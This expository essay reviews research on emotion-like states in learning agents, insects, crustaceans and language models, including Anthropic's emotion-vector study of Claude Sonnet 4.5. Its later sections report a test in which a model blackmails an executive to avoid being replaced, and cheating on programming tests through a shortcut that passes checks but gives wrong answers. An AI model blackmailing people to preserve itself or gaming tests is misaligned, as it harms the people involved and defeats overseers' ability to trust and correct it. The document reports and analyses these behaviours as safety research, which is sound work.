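As in the optimal reward problem, the researchers looked for the reward that led to the best results. They searched by genetic programming, with each candidate reward written as a formula. One formula might give an agent 1 point for each prey and subtract 0.1 for every earlier visit to its current square. In each generation, the search kept the formulas of the fittest agents and altered the others, either by changing part of a formula or by swapping parts between two formulas. The researchers then identified five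 signals in the winning formulas.

| Signal | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness | The external reward an action should bring at once | This move usually catches a prey |
| Value | The long-term reward an action should bring | This move leads towards good hunting ground |
| Advantage | How an action compares with the best one available | This move is worth 3 and the best is worth 5, so the advantage is −2 |
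| Predictability | How likely an action is to lead to a particular place | This move works nine times out of ten |
| Novelty | How unfamiliar a place is, with the sign reversed | The agent has been here 40 times |

Advantage here is a comparison with the best action, whereas Bennett and colleagues' model of regret uses the average one.

To test whether the signals were useful elsewhere, the researchers built several worlds based on Pac-Man that were much larger and more complex than the grids. An agent's reward there was a weighted sum of the five signals, and the researchers tried random weights. The signals guided the agents better than the external reward alone. The researchers had to find new weights for these worlds, so only the list of signals carried over.

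Finally, they compared the five signals with the main dimensions of appraisal theory, which are novelty, intrinsic pleasantness, relevance to one's motives, ability to cope, and social considerations. They concluded that the signals behave in ways related to how people and animals evaluate events. The match for novelty is obvious, and fitness corresponds reasonably well to pleasantness. The social dimension is harder to match to any of the five.

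The search did not use appraisal theory, so the resemblance is some evidence for convergence. But its inputs limited what it could find. The starting formulas used quantities such as the number of visits to a place, the value of an action, and the distance to an estimated goal. The search could easily turn visit counts into a novelty signal, and it needed only a subtraction to turn action values into an advantage. Sequeira and colleagues note that the signals rely on information that most reinforcement learning algorithms already use.

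The search could also add signals only to the reward, so it could not have produced an interrupt or a mood that changes the learning rate, however useful either would have been. The experiment therefore supports the fairly modest claim that a learning agent with limited perception does better if it evaluates events in several ways, and that the most helpful evaluations are ones it can make with little computation from what it already stores. A stricter test would compare these five signals with five others built at random from the same ingredients.

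### Emotion names for a lunar lander

Another approach is to leave the agent as it is and look for emotion-like patterns in the numbers it already computes. Alberto Hernández-Marcos and Eduardo Ros did this in *A generic self-learning emotional framework for machines*, hypothesizing that every emotion corresponds to a distinct pattern over time in quantities such as recent and expected future rewards. For example, if rewards are average but the prediction has just dropped to negative, the pattern corresponds to fear. If the prediction has dropped only from good to average, it corresponds to anger, because the threat looks manageable.

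They started with a program that had already learned to land a simulated spacecraft, then went through these steps:

1. They recorded its reward and its predicted future reward at every moment of 60 landings, and took from these 20,220 sequences, each 20 steps long.
2. They trained a second network to compress the 40 numbers in each sequence into five.
3. A clustering program sorted the compressed sequences into eight groups.
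4. They named each group by finding the closest match in a table of 30 patterns.

The groups were named distress, fear, concern, neutral, excitement, satisfaction and two degrees of optimism. The positive groups made up 44.1% of the sequences and the negative ones 26.1%, which fits a program that usually lands safely.

The researchers then showed short clips of landings to 96 people, who did not know the emotion names, and asked them to rate how pleasant, how aroused and how in control the pilot's state seemed. The game shows no pilot, so the raters had no face to read. Average pleasantness rose in a sensible order, from distress, fear and concern to the two degrees of optimism and to satisfaction. Raters could tell nearly all the groups apart, but not the two degrees of optimism.

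The agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The names come from a table the researchers wrote. They call the choice of eight groups arbitrary, since seven fitted about as well and the result depended somewhat on the program's random starting point. The raters also watched the spacecraft rather than the numbers. People who see a spacecraft tip over beside the landing pad will suppose its pilot is frightened, and the program's predicted reward falls at the same moment because tipping over lowers its score. The agreement shows that reward and value track the kinds of situation in which people expect emotions.

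The groups also had no effect on the lander's behaviour. Hernández-Marcos and Ros propose giving the agent its emotional state as an extra input, which they expect to improve its behaviour, but they did not try this in the experiment. Like the program that chooses advertisements, the lander therefore has quantities that resemble emotions but no functional emotions.

### Simulated prey and their predators

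Darwin noticed that finches in the Galápagos, which had evolved without predators, were not afraid of people. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, tried to reproduce the evolution of fear in a computer. They extended an earlier simulation, *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024), in which agents learn from rewards inherited from their parents and die of hunger or old age.

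In the new version, prey eat food that appears at random places, and predators eat prey. An agent that stores enough energy may reproduce. Each newborn has to learn how to behave from scratch, and inherits only four numbers, which set its reward:

*reward = w₁ × food eaten + 0.01 × w₂ × effort of moving + 0.1 × w₃ × closeness of the nearest prey + 0.1 × w₄ × closeness of the nearest predator*

Closeness runs from 0, when nothing is in range, to 1 on contact. If a prey animal has inherited a *w₄* of −20, it loses 0.1 × 20 × 0.5 = 1 point at every step when a predator is at a closeness of 0.5, so it learns to keep away. If *w₄* is positive, it gains points when a predator is in range. The weights began close to zero and changed a little at random with each birth. The researchers ran the simulation five times, for nearly 500 generations of prey each time.

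In three of the five runs, most prey evolved a negative weight for predators, which works like an inborn fear. In the other two, most evolved a positive weight, along with a strong liking for each other's company. Kanagawa and Doya suspect that safety in numbers had made individual fear less necessary. About midway through one run, the prey split into two lineages, one that stayed in groups and one whose members lived more alone and turned away more sharply from predators. The more solitary lineage eventually outnumbered the other.

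The outcome depended on the conditions. When predators had larger mouths and so caught prey more easily, the prey showed stronger fear and more attraction to other prey. In a world with more food, most prey had positive weights for predators, but the researchers could use only five of the 13 runs for that result because extinctions were so common.

They also replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls. An agent lost 10 units of energy each time it fell into one, and it needed 20 to 30 to reproduce. In all five runs that avoided extinction, the agents evolved an attraction to pitfalls. Food had piled up around them, so the agents that went there ate better, and some survived three or four falls. Unlike predators, pitfalls also didn't chase agents or multiply.

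The simulation is better evidence than the lander because nobody built in fear of predators, and selection could make the weight on seeing one positive or negative. But Kanagawa and Doya decided in advance that seeing a predator would be rewarding or punishing, so evolution only had to choose the sign and size of the weight. Some runs evolved positive weights, which shows that fear is one good solution among others, even for prey with the same bodies in the same world.

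The simulated fear is also much simpler than an animal's. Each prey's network receives only what its sensors currently register, along with its speed, direction and energy. Once the predator is out of view, the prey has no internal state that could keep it on guard.

### Foragers with a memory

An agent needs memory to have anything like a mood. Recurrent networks have memory because their activity at each step feeds into the next. In a few recent experiments, researchers trained such networks to forage without any human data, and the evidence on whether mood-like states appear is mixed.

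The clearest negative result comes from *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning* (2024), in which agents had to find food by sight and could harm themselves by overeating. Agents with recurrent networks had enough information to estimate how hungry they were, but they did not learn to use it to hold back. Agents given an explicit hunger signal stopped overeating and did better at the task.

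*Emergence of Internal State-Modulated Swarming in Multi-Agent Patch Foraging System* (2025) reports a more favourable case, in which simulated foragers kept closer together when their internal resources ran low. The researchers fixed one forager's resources at different levels and observed its network. Most units behaved the same at every level, but two shifted steadily as resources fell. The researchers conclude that this learned representation of the forager's own condition helps to cause the grouping. Training apparently produced a control signal that the designers had not assigned to any unit. The signal tracks a need, so it is closer to hunger than to an emotion.

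In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a world of 96 × 96 squares with cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators that chased them. The agents could see only a small area around them and had to manage hunger, thirst, fatigue and injury. After training, the researchers froze the networks so they could no longer learn, then put them in new arenas. The agents explored widely, then went back to places they remembered. When choosing which feeding place to revisit, they avoided those where they had met more predators. Because the networks were frozen, this caution must have come from memory held in their ongoing activity.

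This lasting effect of danger on behaviour is tied to places, so a record of where predators had been would produce it. A fearful mood would also make the agent warier at a feeding place it had never visited, and perhaps less willing to sleep. The mood would wear off with time. Simmons-Edler and colleagues' world would be a good place to test for this, because an experimenter could expose one of two identical agents to a predator and then move both to the same unfamiliar ground.

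### Four signs of an emotion-like state

Researchers who study animals have already worked out what to look for in such a test. The neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs proposed in 2014 that emotions across species have a few basic features, which they call emotion primitives. *Integrative Model of Human-Animal Interactions* summarises them:

- **Valence:** the state is positive or negative.
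- **Persistence:** it tends to outlast whatever set it off.
- **Scalability:** it can be weak or strong.
- **Generalisation:** different events can set off the same state, and it can affect behaviour in different situations.

These features help separate an emotion from a reflex. A blink ends almost as soon as the puff of air that caused it, and does not make a person more careful about anything else. *Animal emotion* notes that Anderson and Adolphs define emotion very broadly, as a state of the central nervous system that causes bodily, behavioural and cognitive responses, and that they do not expect every animal to have the subjective part.

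The four criteria are fairly easy to meet. The forager's mood in Eldar and colleagues' equations meets them all, although it takes only a couple of lines of code. This makes it more plausible that many agents would arrive at such a state, but it also makes finding one less informative.

Gibson, Anderson and their colleagues at Caltech looked for the four features in fruit flies. In *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus* (2015), they repeatedly passed a shadow over flies in an enclosed arena. The flies walked faster and hopped, and occasionally froze. More shadows produced a stronger response, which continued after the shadows stopped. Shadows also drove feeding flies away from their food, and the flies took longer to return after more shadows.

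The researchers could reproduce this with a "leaky integrator", a quantity that rises with each threat and drains away in between. Suppose each shadow adds 1 to the quantity, a tenth of the total drains away every second, and a fly returns to its food when the total falls below 0.5. After one shadow, the fly stays away for about 7 seconds. After five shadows a second apart, the total reaches 4.1 and the fly stays away for about 20 seconds. A reflex that restarted with each shadow would keep it away for about 7 seconds after the last shadow in both cases. Bennett and colleagues' model of human mood is a similar leaky sum.

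An observer can see the delay but must infer the state behind it. According to Caltech's *Do Fruit Flies Have Emotions*, the team did not set out to show that flies feel fear, and Gibson says their methods can't determine whether flies do.

Later work suggests that threat affects a fly's perception as well as its movements. *Threat gates visual aversion via theta activity in Tachykinergic neurons* reports that threat changes how flies respond to what they see, through neurons that release the signalling chemical tachykinin. This kind of effect helps distinguish a state of the whole system from a single response.

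### Flies that keep to the wall

Mice in an unfamiliar open space tend to stay near the edge, more so when stressed, so researchers often use the time spent there as a measure of anxiety. In *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* (2026), Lueningschroer-Wang, Derksen and colleagues gave flies a similar test. They put each fly in a round arena one centimetre across, filmed it for ten minutes, and measured how closely it followed the wall and how much it walked. They treat wall-following as an indicator of valence and walking as one of arousal.

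After a day alone without food on a shaking platform, male flies walked more and kept closer to the wall. After another day with food, company and no shaking, both behaviors returned to normal. Electric shocks and heat also increased both behaviors. Flies that had eaten diazepam (Valium), an anti-anxiety drug, followed the wall less but walked just as much. Activating a group of neurons that signal reward reduced wall-following, and silencing them increased it.

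A range of bad experiences has similar effects on flies, which is good evidence for generalisation. The evidence for persistence is weaker, because the effect of a simple shake had gone after half an hour, though that is still much longer than the shake itself. Wall-following isn't a pure measure of fear, since flies partly do it to explore the boundary. Starving flies may also walk more because they are looking for food.

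The researchers also found that wild-caught flies kept closer to the wall and walked more than two inbred laboratory strains, which had lived for many generations with plenty of food and no predators. Inbreeding may explain the difference, rather than a loss of fear in the absence of threats, as with Darwin's finches. A laboratory strain that the team had crossed with another for 110 generations behaved more like the wild flies.

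### Crayfish, crabs and bees

The best-known experiments on anxiety in invertebrates used crayfish. *Social harassment induces anxiety-like behaviour in crayfish* describes a plus-shaped tank with two dark arms and two lit ones, each 25 cm long and 10 cm wide. The experimenter keeps the crayfish under a small cover in the centre for a minute, then releases it and films where it explores.

Crayfish avoid the lit arms of a maze after physical stress or harassment by other crayfish. The threat is gone by the time they enter the maze, so researchers call the behaviour anxiety-like rather than fear-like. The review *Serotonin in Animal Cognition and Behavior* reports that stressed crayfish had more serotonin in their brains, that giving crayfish serotonin made them avoid the light, and that the anti-anxiety drug chlordiazepoxide reduced the avoidance. These results make a stronger case than the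 avoidance alone because they link the behaviour to an internal state that experimenters can raise or lower.

Results from other crustaceans are mixed. Swimming crab larvae given serotonin spent less time in the centre of an open space, according to *Metabolomics Reveal Key Metabolic Pathway Responses to Anxiety State Regulated by Serotonin*. In *Acute fluoxetine exposure alters crab anxiety-like behaviour, but not aggressiveness*, however, shore crabs became bolder when given fluoxetine (Prozac), which generally makes more serotonin available between neurons. Untreated crabs spent 200 seconds of the test in the dark zone on average, and crabs on the higher dose spent 132. They moved no faster or slower, so the drug had not simply made them sluggish. The researchers acknowledge that the result conflicts with other studies.

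The results in flies were also inconsistent. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues either reduced or increased the protein that clears serotonin, which should have opposite effects on the amount of serotonin available. Both changes made flies follow the wall less, and one of these results contradicts earlier work.

A bias in judgement would be closer to what people mean by a bad mood than a simple response like avoiding light. To test for one, an experimenter teaches an animal that one smell means food and another means something unpleasant, then offers a smell in between. An animal in a bad state should treat the ambiguous smell as a sign of something unpleasant more often than an animal in a good state. It should also respond normally to the food smell, because otherwise it may just have lost its appetite. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues mention evidence of a negative bias in honeybees.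 Such a bias would be a strong sign of generalisation, since the experience that caused the bad state has nothing to do with the smell.

### Inheritance or convergence

If crayfish, flies and people all have an anxiety-like state, they may have inherited it from a common ancestor. In the convergence argument, the shared state is instead evidence that different animals evolved the same solution separately. The last common ancestor of flies and people lived more than 500 million years ago. If it already had a lasting defensive state, then the fly's state and ours evolved once, and both lineages kept it.

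The drug experiments make this problem worse. Diazepam and its relatives act on receptors for GABA, a chemical that quiets neurons, and they work on flies because flies have similar receptors. We should expect shared receptors and shared serotonin if animals inherited parts of the system. The chlordiazepoxide result therefore supports the claim that crayfish anxiety resembles human anxiety, but not the claim that the two arose separately. Systems that evolved separately could use quite different chemicals and receptors.

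Animals can share inherited parts, however, without having inherited the whole mechanism. The eyes of octopuses and vertebrates evolved convergently, for example, even though related genes from a common ancestor help build both. Serotonin may likewise be an old chemical that took on new uses in different animals, which would fit its inconsistent effects in crabs and flies.

*Animal emotion* reports that Anderson and Adolphs regard emotion primitives as similar to human emotions without assuming that the two share an origin. *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression* finds an architecture shared across species, in which many kinds of signal feed into one state and that state drives many responses, though the breadth and coordination of the responses vary a lot between species. This architecture could be inherited from a common ancestor, or it could be what any animal needs to coordinate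 its responses to varied threats.

Finding defensive states in more arthropods would add little evidence that such states evolve independently. Flies, bees, crayfish and crabs may all have inherited theirs from one early arthropod, so together they add at most one independent origin to that of the vertebrates. Evidence from more distantly related groups would be more useful, especially if the groups in between lacked such states.

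Artificial agents share no ancestor with animals and have no serotonin, so biological ancestry can't explain why their signals resemble animal emotions. But reinforcement learning took many of its ideas from research on how animals learn from reward and punishment, so it isn't surprising that prediction errors look a bit like joy and distress. This weakens the lander study in particular, because the emotions in it are patterns in two quantities that the algorithm had from the start.

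Kanagawa and Doya's prey are less influenced by shared ancestry with us or by their designers, because algorithms for learning from rewards don't specify whether seeing a predator should be pleasant or unpleasant. The foragers whose network came to track their own resources are even less influenced by their designers, at least in the signal itself. But the prey's fear has no memory, and the foragers' signal is a kind of hunger. The flies have a lasting, general defensive state that looks much more like an emotion, but they are related to us, so we may share that state through common ancestry.

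Language models inherit in another way, by learning from text that people wrote. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) suggests that the functional emotions researchers have found in these models may be a convergent solution to building a generally intelligent system, but acknowledges that they may simply reflect patterns in the training data.

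## Emotion representations in language models

Language models often write as if they had emotions. They sound enthusiastic about a creative project or worried about a user who mentions chest pains, although developers don't usually train them to show feelings. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) investigates why by looking inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers work.

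Developers train such a model in two stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of mostly human writing. In post-training, it learns to write the replies of one character, a helpful AI assistant. Keeping track of emotions helps the model predict text, because an angry customer and a satisfied one write different letters. Sofroniew and colleagues suspected that the model would still use what it had learned about people's emotions when writing as the assistant.

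### Turning stories into vectors

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called the model's activity at that token. An emotion vector is a list of the same length that shows how this activity tends to differ when a passage involves a particular emotion. The researchers built one for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "brooding" and "desperate".

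1. They had Sonnet 4.5 write 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, or 205,200 in all. The instructions banned the emotion word and its synonyms, so a story had to convey the emotion through what the character did, said and thought.
2. They ran the stories back through the model and averaged its activity over each one, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear.
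3. For each emotion, they averaged over its 1,200 stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions.
4. They ran emotionally neutral dialogues through the model and found the main patterns of variation in its activity there, enough to account for half of the variation. They removed these patterns from every vector.

Suppose a model had only three units and the researchers studied only two emotions. Its average activity is (6, 4, 5) on happy stories and (2, 2, 5) on sad ones, so the overall average is (4, 3, 5). Subtracting this from the happy average gives a happy vector of (2, 1, 0). The third unit was equally active in both kinds of story, perhaps because both were fiction, so its value is 0. If the second unit also varies a lot in the neutral dialogues, for instance with sentence length, the last step removes its contribution and leaves (2, 0, 0).

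Researchers can read a vector by measuring how closely the model's activity at a token points in the vector's direction. They can also steer with it by adding some of the vector to the activity, or subtracting it, while the model runs. Sofroniew and colleagues give steering strength as a fraction of the typical size of the activity, so a strength of 0.05 means adding a vector one-twentieth that size.

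Similar emotions had similar vectors. The 171 vectors differed most along a dimension that matched valence, which had a correlation of 0.81 with human ratings for the 45 words that people had rated in an earlier study. The next largest dimension matched arousal, with a correlation of 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues weren't surprised, because they expected a much simpler program to recover a similar map from the stories, or even from the emotion words themselves. They treated the result as a basic check that the method worked.

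### What the vectors respond to

To test whether the vectors also respond to emotional situations in which nobody names an emotion, the researchers wrote 12 messages describing such situations and measured the model's activity just before it replied. A message from someone whose dog had died that morning activated the "sad" vector, and one from someone with an intruder at the door and a dying phone activated "afraid". All 12 also activated "loving", possibly because the model was preparing a kind reply.

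Particular words such as "died" could still have activated the vectors. To rule this out, the researchers wrote messages in which only a number changed. In one, the user says they just took a given dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. As the dose rose towards life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less so, according to Anthropic's summary.

In another version, the user feels great, says the pain has gone and asks for help getting more of the drug. The researchers compared a dose of 1,000 mg with one of 8,000 mg. The model's early layers showed no clear difference, but in the later layers the "terrified" vector was more active at the higher dose. The user is cheerful in both cases, so the vector can't simply reflect the user's mood. It seems to represent how dangerous the situation is, which makes it resemble an appraisal, although the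 danger is to the user, not the model.

The vectors don't seem to carry over details from the stories used to make them. When the researchers steered with them and asked the model what had just happened, it usually replied that the conversation had just started and that it had no information. It didn't invent stories about evictions or lost rings.

### Steering the model's preferences

A vector that responds to emotional text might have no effect on what the model does. To test for an effect, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities, from helping with poetry to planning a terrorist attack. They asked the model which activity it would prefer in every possible pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. They then converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data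 into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583.

They next asked the model how it would feel about each activity and measured the emotion vectors as it processed the description. The "blissful" vector was more active for activities with higher ratings (correlation 0.71), and the "hostile" vector was less active for them (−0.74).

To test whether the vectors influenced the choices, the researchers steered the model on the words describing half of the activities but not the other half. Steering with "blissful" raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that began level with another would be chosen over it 77% of the time after gaining 212 points and 15% of the time after losing 303. Across the 35 vectors they tested, the better a vector had predicted the original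 preferences, the more steering with it changed them, with a correlation of 0.85.

This steering had a strength of 0.5, which is very large. Sofroniew and colleagues also asked the model to describe some of the activities while steering it at different strengths. At 0.3, steering with "blissful" led it to call defrauding the elderly "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, its answer was about making someone's day brighter and no longer mentioned fraud. Some of the change in ratings may therefore have come from the model losing track of the activity. The researchers acknowledge that strong steering can confuse the model in this way.

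Steering also can't show that the model normally relies on a vector when it chooses. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes a study by Gilg and colleagues, who extracted a vector for how much a model prefers a task. Adding it could make Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, choose tasks it would otherwise have turned down. But removing it left ordinary choices essentially unchanged, which suggests the vector was at most part of the mechanism. Steering had no detectable effect in a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B.

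### Desperation, blackmail and cheating

The most widely quoted results come from a blackmail test. The model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email and learns that the company will soon replace it with another system. It also learns that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues had to use an earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised too readily that it was in a test and never resorted to blackmail. The results don't give blackmail rates for the model that Anthropic released.

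A second test measured reward hacking, which means getting a good score on a task while defeating its purpose. In one programming problem, the model had to write a function that adds up a list of numbers. One test case required it to add 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than the best honest solution. The model could pass only by noticing that the numbers in the test lists were evenly spaced, which allows a shortcut formula. One solution checked only ten numbers for even spacing before using the formula, so it would give wrong answers for many other lists.

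| Steering, at a strength of 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Against "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Against "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Each row is a separate experiment, and the researchers changed one vector at a time. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) mistakenly attribute the 72% to raising "desperate" while suppressing "calm".

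Across seven impossible programming tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with strong steering against "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering towards it. With "calm", the same change in steering lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%. Even this steering was much weaker than in the preference experiment, at no more than a tenth of the typical size of the model's internal activity, and the model could still reason and write code. Confusion is therefore a less likely explanation here than it was for the preferences.

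Other emotions had less predictable effects. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so a bad mood in general can't be what drives it. Steering towards "angry" increased blackmail at low strengths, but at high strengths the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Steering against "nervous" also increased blackmail, and the model then expressed few moral reservations, so nervousness seems to have been restraining it.

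Steering towards "desperate" sometimes left no trace in the writing, as when the model cheated on the adding task but its account of the task stayed composed. Steering against "calm" was easier to spot, because the model began to write in capital letters and interrupt itself. Someone who reads only the text would therefore miss some of these vectors' influence.

The "desperate" vector also became active without steering. In one attempt at the adding task, it rose with each failed test and fell once the shortcut had passed. In a long programming session, it rose when the model noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had work to do. The programming session fits the theory that emotions help agents cope with limited resources, but it is a single transcript that the researchers chose as an illustration. The desperate state also made cheating more likely, so it isn't an obvious example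 of good control.

### An emotion for each moment

Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, especially for predicting what comes next. That emotion may belong to the user, the assistant or a character in a story. A desperate person, by contrast, stays desperate for a while, even while reading a cheerful sentence.

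They wrote eight messages that the assistant would likely answer with a different emotion from the user's, such as one from somebody who has put all their retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The readings at the end of the user's message were almost unrelated to those at the start of the reply (a correlation of 0.11), but the readings at the start of the reply predicted the emotional tone of the rest of it well (0.87). Within a few tokens, the model had switched from the user's emotion to the one it was about to express.

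Which vector is active also depends on which person the text refers to. If a text introduces a calm woman and an angry man and later refers to "her", the "calm" vector becomes active again at that word. The model has one set of vectors for the current speaker and another for the other person in the conversation, and it uses the same two sets whether the speaker is the user, the assistant or a character with an ordinary name. The researchers found no vectors reserved for the assistant.

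The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state. They generated dialogues in which a character has an emotion but hides it or talks about something unrelated, and trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions it was from the model's activity. On new dialogues of the same kinds, the classifier was right between 39% and 83% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues.

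Vectors made from concealed emotions turned out to represent the concealment rather than the hidden emotion. When the researchers steered with the vector for hidden sadness, a character whose grandmother had just died said he was fine. Steering with these vectors had little or no effect on blackmail, whereas a vector that represented secret anger would probably have increased it.

The vectors therefore show three of the four features that Anderson and Adolphs look for in animals. They distinguish good from bad, they vary in strength, as in the painkiller example, and many different situations activate the same vector. They don't show the fourth, persistence, though Sofroniew and colleagues allow that the model may hold a lasting state in a form their methods can't detect.

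### Does the emotion reorganise anything?

Goldenberg and Gross think an emotion must interpret situations flexibly and, in response, reorganise how the whole system works, much like the emotion modes that Oatley and Johnson-Laird describe. They don't think it needs a face, a body or conscious feeling. They think Sofroniew and colleagues have partly shown flexible interpretation but haven't shown the reorganisation.

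They have a reservation even about interpretation, because a single fixed vector for fear looks to them more like the concept of fear than like the emotion. Brain-imaging studies of human emotion have not found a consistent pattern for fear or for anger, and the same emotion looks different across people and occasions. This comparison is weaker than it appears. Each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, so the method would produce a single vector however much the stories differed. The brain studies also compare many people, while these vectors come from one network.

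Goldenberg and Gross's second objection is more serious. A frightened person attends to the threat, decides faster and stays alert for some time. They argue that Claude's emotion vectors don't narrow attention, speed up decisions or produce any lasting change in how it weighs information, because the model performs the same fixed sequence of calculations for every token.

The claim about attention doesn't follow from the fixed sequence. Claude is a transformer, a type of network that looks back over the earlier tokens each time it processes a new one. It gives every earlier token a score for relevance, *s*, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

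*weight on token i = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)*

The model then draws information from the earlier tokens in proportion to these weights. The formula never changes, but the scores depend on the model's current activity, and an emotion vector is part of that activity. Suppose two earlier words, "deadline" and "privacy", each have a score of 1, so each gets half the weight. If adding the "desperate" vector raises the score of "deadline" to 3, its weight rises to 88% and that of "privacy" falls to 12%, so the model's attention narrows to the threat.

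The results on blackmail and cheating don't show whether emotion vectors direct a model's attention, because they record what the model did and not what it attended to. There is a hint in the preference experiment, where steering had a strong effect only in the middle layers. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that parts of the network may attend to the more attractive option using the valence represented there. A direct test would steer the model towards fear and measure how much attention it gives to the threatening parts of a text, much as psychologists test whether witnesses remember the gun better than the face.

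Looking back at earlier text also lets a transformer remain influenced by it. In one experiment, a user writes that a ten-year marriage has been going either really well or really badly, then describes an anniversary party in identical words. The model's representations of the party were almost the same in the early layers. In the later layers, the "happy" vector was more active when the marriage was going well, especially just before the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore think that persistence may be the wrong thing to look for in a transformer, since it can retrieve an emotion when needed.

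That is a fair reply to the claim that nothing carries over, but it doesn't show anything like a mood. Any careful reader would interpret the party differently after hearing that the marriage was in trouble. A mood would also affect something unrelated, as a bad state might make a honeybee treat an ambiguous smell as an unpleasant one. The steering experiments don't test for this either. In the blackmail scenario, the researchers steered the model throughout, so any persistence came from the steering. They could instead steer it for the first few paragraphs, stop, and then check whether the steering still affected its next, unrelated decision.

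Goldenberg and Gross are largely right about speed, since a standard transformer does the same amount of computation for each token, however urgent the situation. A model can still decide sooner by writing less reasoning first, or later by rechecking its work.

Williams describes an experiment by Han and colleagues in which one vector had this second effect and several others. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to move through a maze described in text, where stepping on one emoji earned a reward and stepping on another brought a penalty. They then extracted a reward vector and a penalty vector from the model's activity on the different routes, and the two pointed in nearly opposite directions. Readings along this axis also reflected whether the model had succeeded or failed at unrelated problems, including mathematics.

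Steering towards the penalty vector made the model repeatedly doubt itself and restart its reasoning. It also refused more requests and became less confident in its answers. The same steering worked on a copy of the model that had never seen the maze, so the training had used a signal that was already there. This single signal for how well things are going changes persistence, caution and confidence together, which is closer to what Goldenberg and Gross ask for than anything in the Claude study. It also resembles the running measure of success in theories of mood. However, the steering supplied the signal from outside, and the experiment doesn't show that it would last on its own or that the changes would help the model.

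### Results from other models

The map of emotions also appears in quite different models. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a model that was pretrained but not trained as an assistant. Sonnet 4.5 again wrote 205,200 stories from the same instructions. The main axis correlated with human ratings of valence at 0.72, compared with 0.81 for Claude. The correlation for arousal reached 0.67, but only in the later layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

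van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Vectors in Open-Source LLMs*, found correlations with valence of up to 0.76 and 0.83 in two smaller models. In one of them, Gemma-4-E4B, the pattern was strong in the early layers and collapsed in the later ones, whereas in Claude it stayed fairly stable through most of the network. Results also depend heavily on method. Jeong (2026), in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, compared vectors for 21 emotions across twelve small models. According to Hollowell, this work showed that differences in technical choices alone can reduce the agreement between two studies to almost nothing.

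Steering also works in small models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering changed behaviour at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters. But it also made one model produce Chinese words and another produce emoji, so the vectors can affect more than emotion.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, steered Qwen3-8B along valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). Some settings improved its reasoning or made it safer, and in tasks with many steps the effects accumulated from one decision to the next. The effects were rarely linear, which Sun and colleagues connect with the finding that people perform worst when extremely agitated or barely aroused. A simpler explanation is that strong steering in almost any direction eventually degrades a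 network's output, so a curve that rises and then falls isn't enough to show that the model responds to stress as people do.

Emotional language in a user's message has much weaker effects than steering. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, put a sentence expressing happiness, anger, fear or another emotion in front of questions from six standard tests and gave them to three models. Accuracy usually changed very little, even when the wording was stronger, although the effects varied more on questions about social situations. This fits the finding that Claude separates the user's emotion from the one in its reply, so a user's fury doesn't necessarily make the model furious. The large effects of steering may therefore be a poor guide to how much emotion matters in everyday use.

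These replications don't count as evidence that different minds arrive at emotion independently, because all the models learned from human writing. Novels, letters and online arguments show how fear, anger and joy relate to each other, what makes people desperate, and what desperate people do. A model that learns to predict such text will pick up much of this, whether or not it has any use for emotions. Hollowell found part of the valence pattern, with a correlation of 0.48, in Gemma's stored representations of individual tokens, before the network had processed any surrounding text. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that steering doesn't solve this problem, since a model uses its emotion concepts to predict text, and changing them will change what it writes. The blackmail may simply be what the model has learned to predict from a desperate character.

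### Emotion vectors in safety testing

Anthropic has begun to use emotion vectors to assess its models. Its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, included an assessment of the model's welfare. *Emotion Probes*, a set of notes on the card, explains that the company read the emotion vectors while asking the model 450 questions about its own circumstances. The readings were less negative than those of earlier models. The company treats them as modest evidence when they agree with what the model says and does. *Section 5*, from the same notes, adds that Anthropic used emotion vectors to investigate episodes in which distress seemed to lead to reward hacking.

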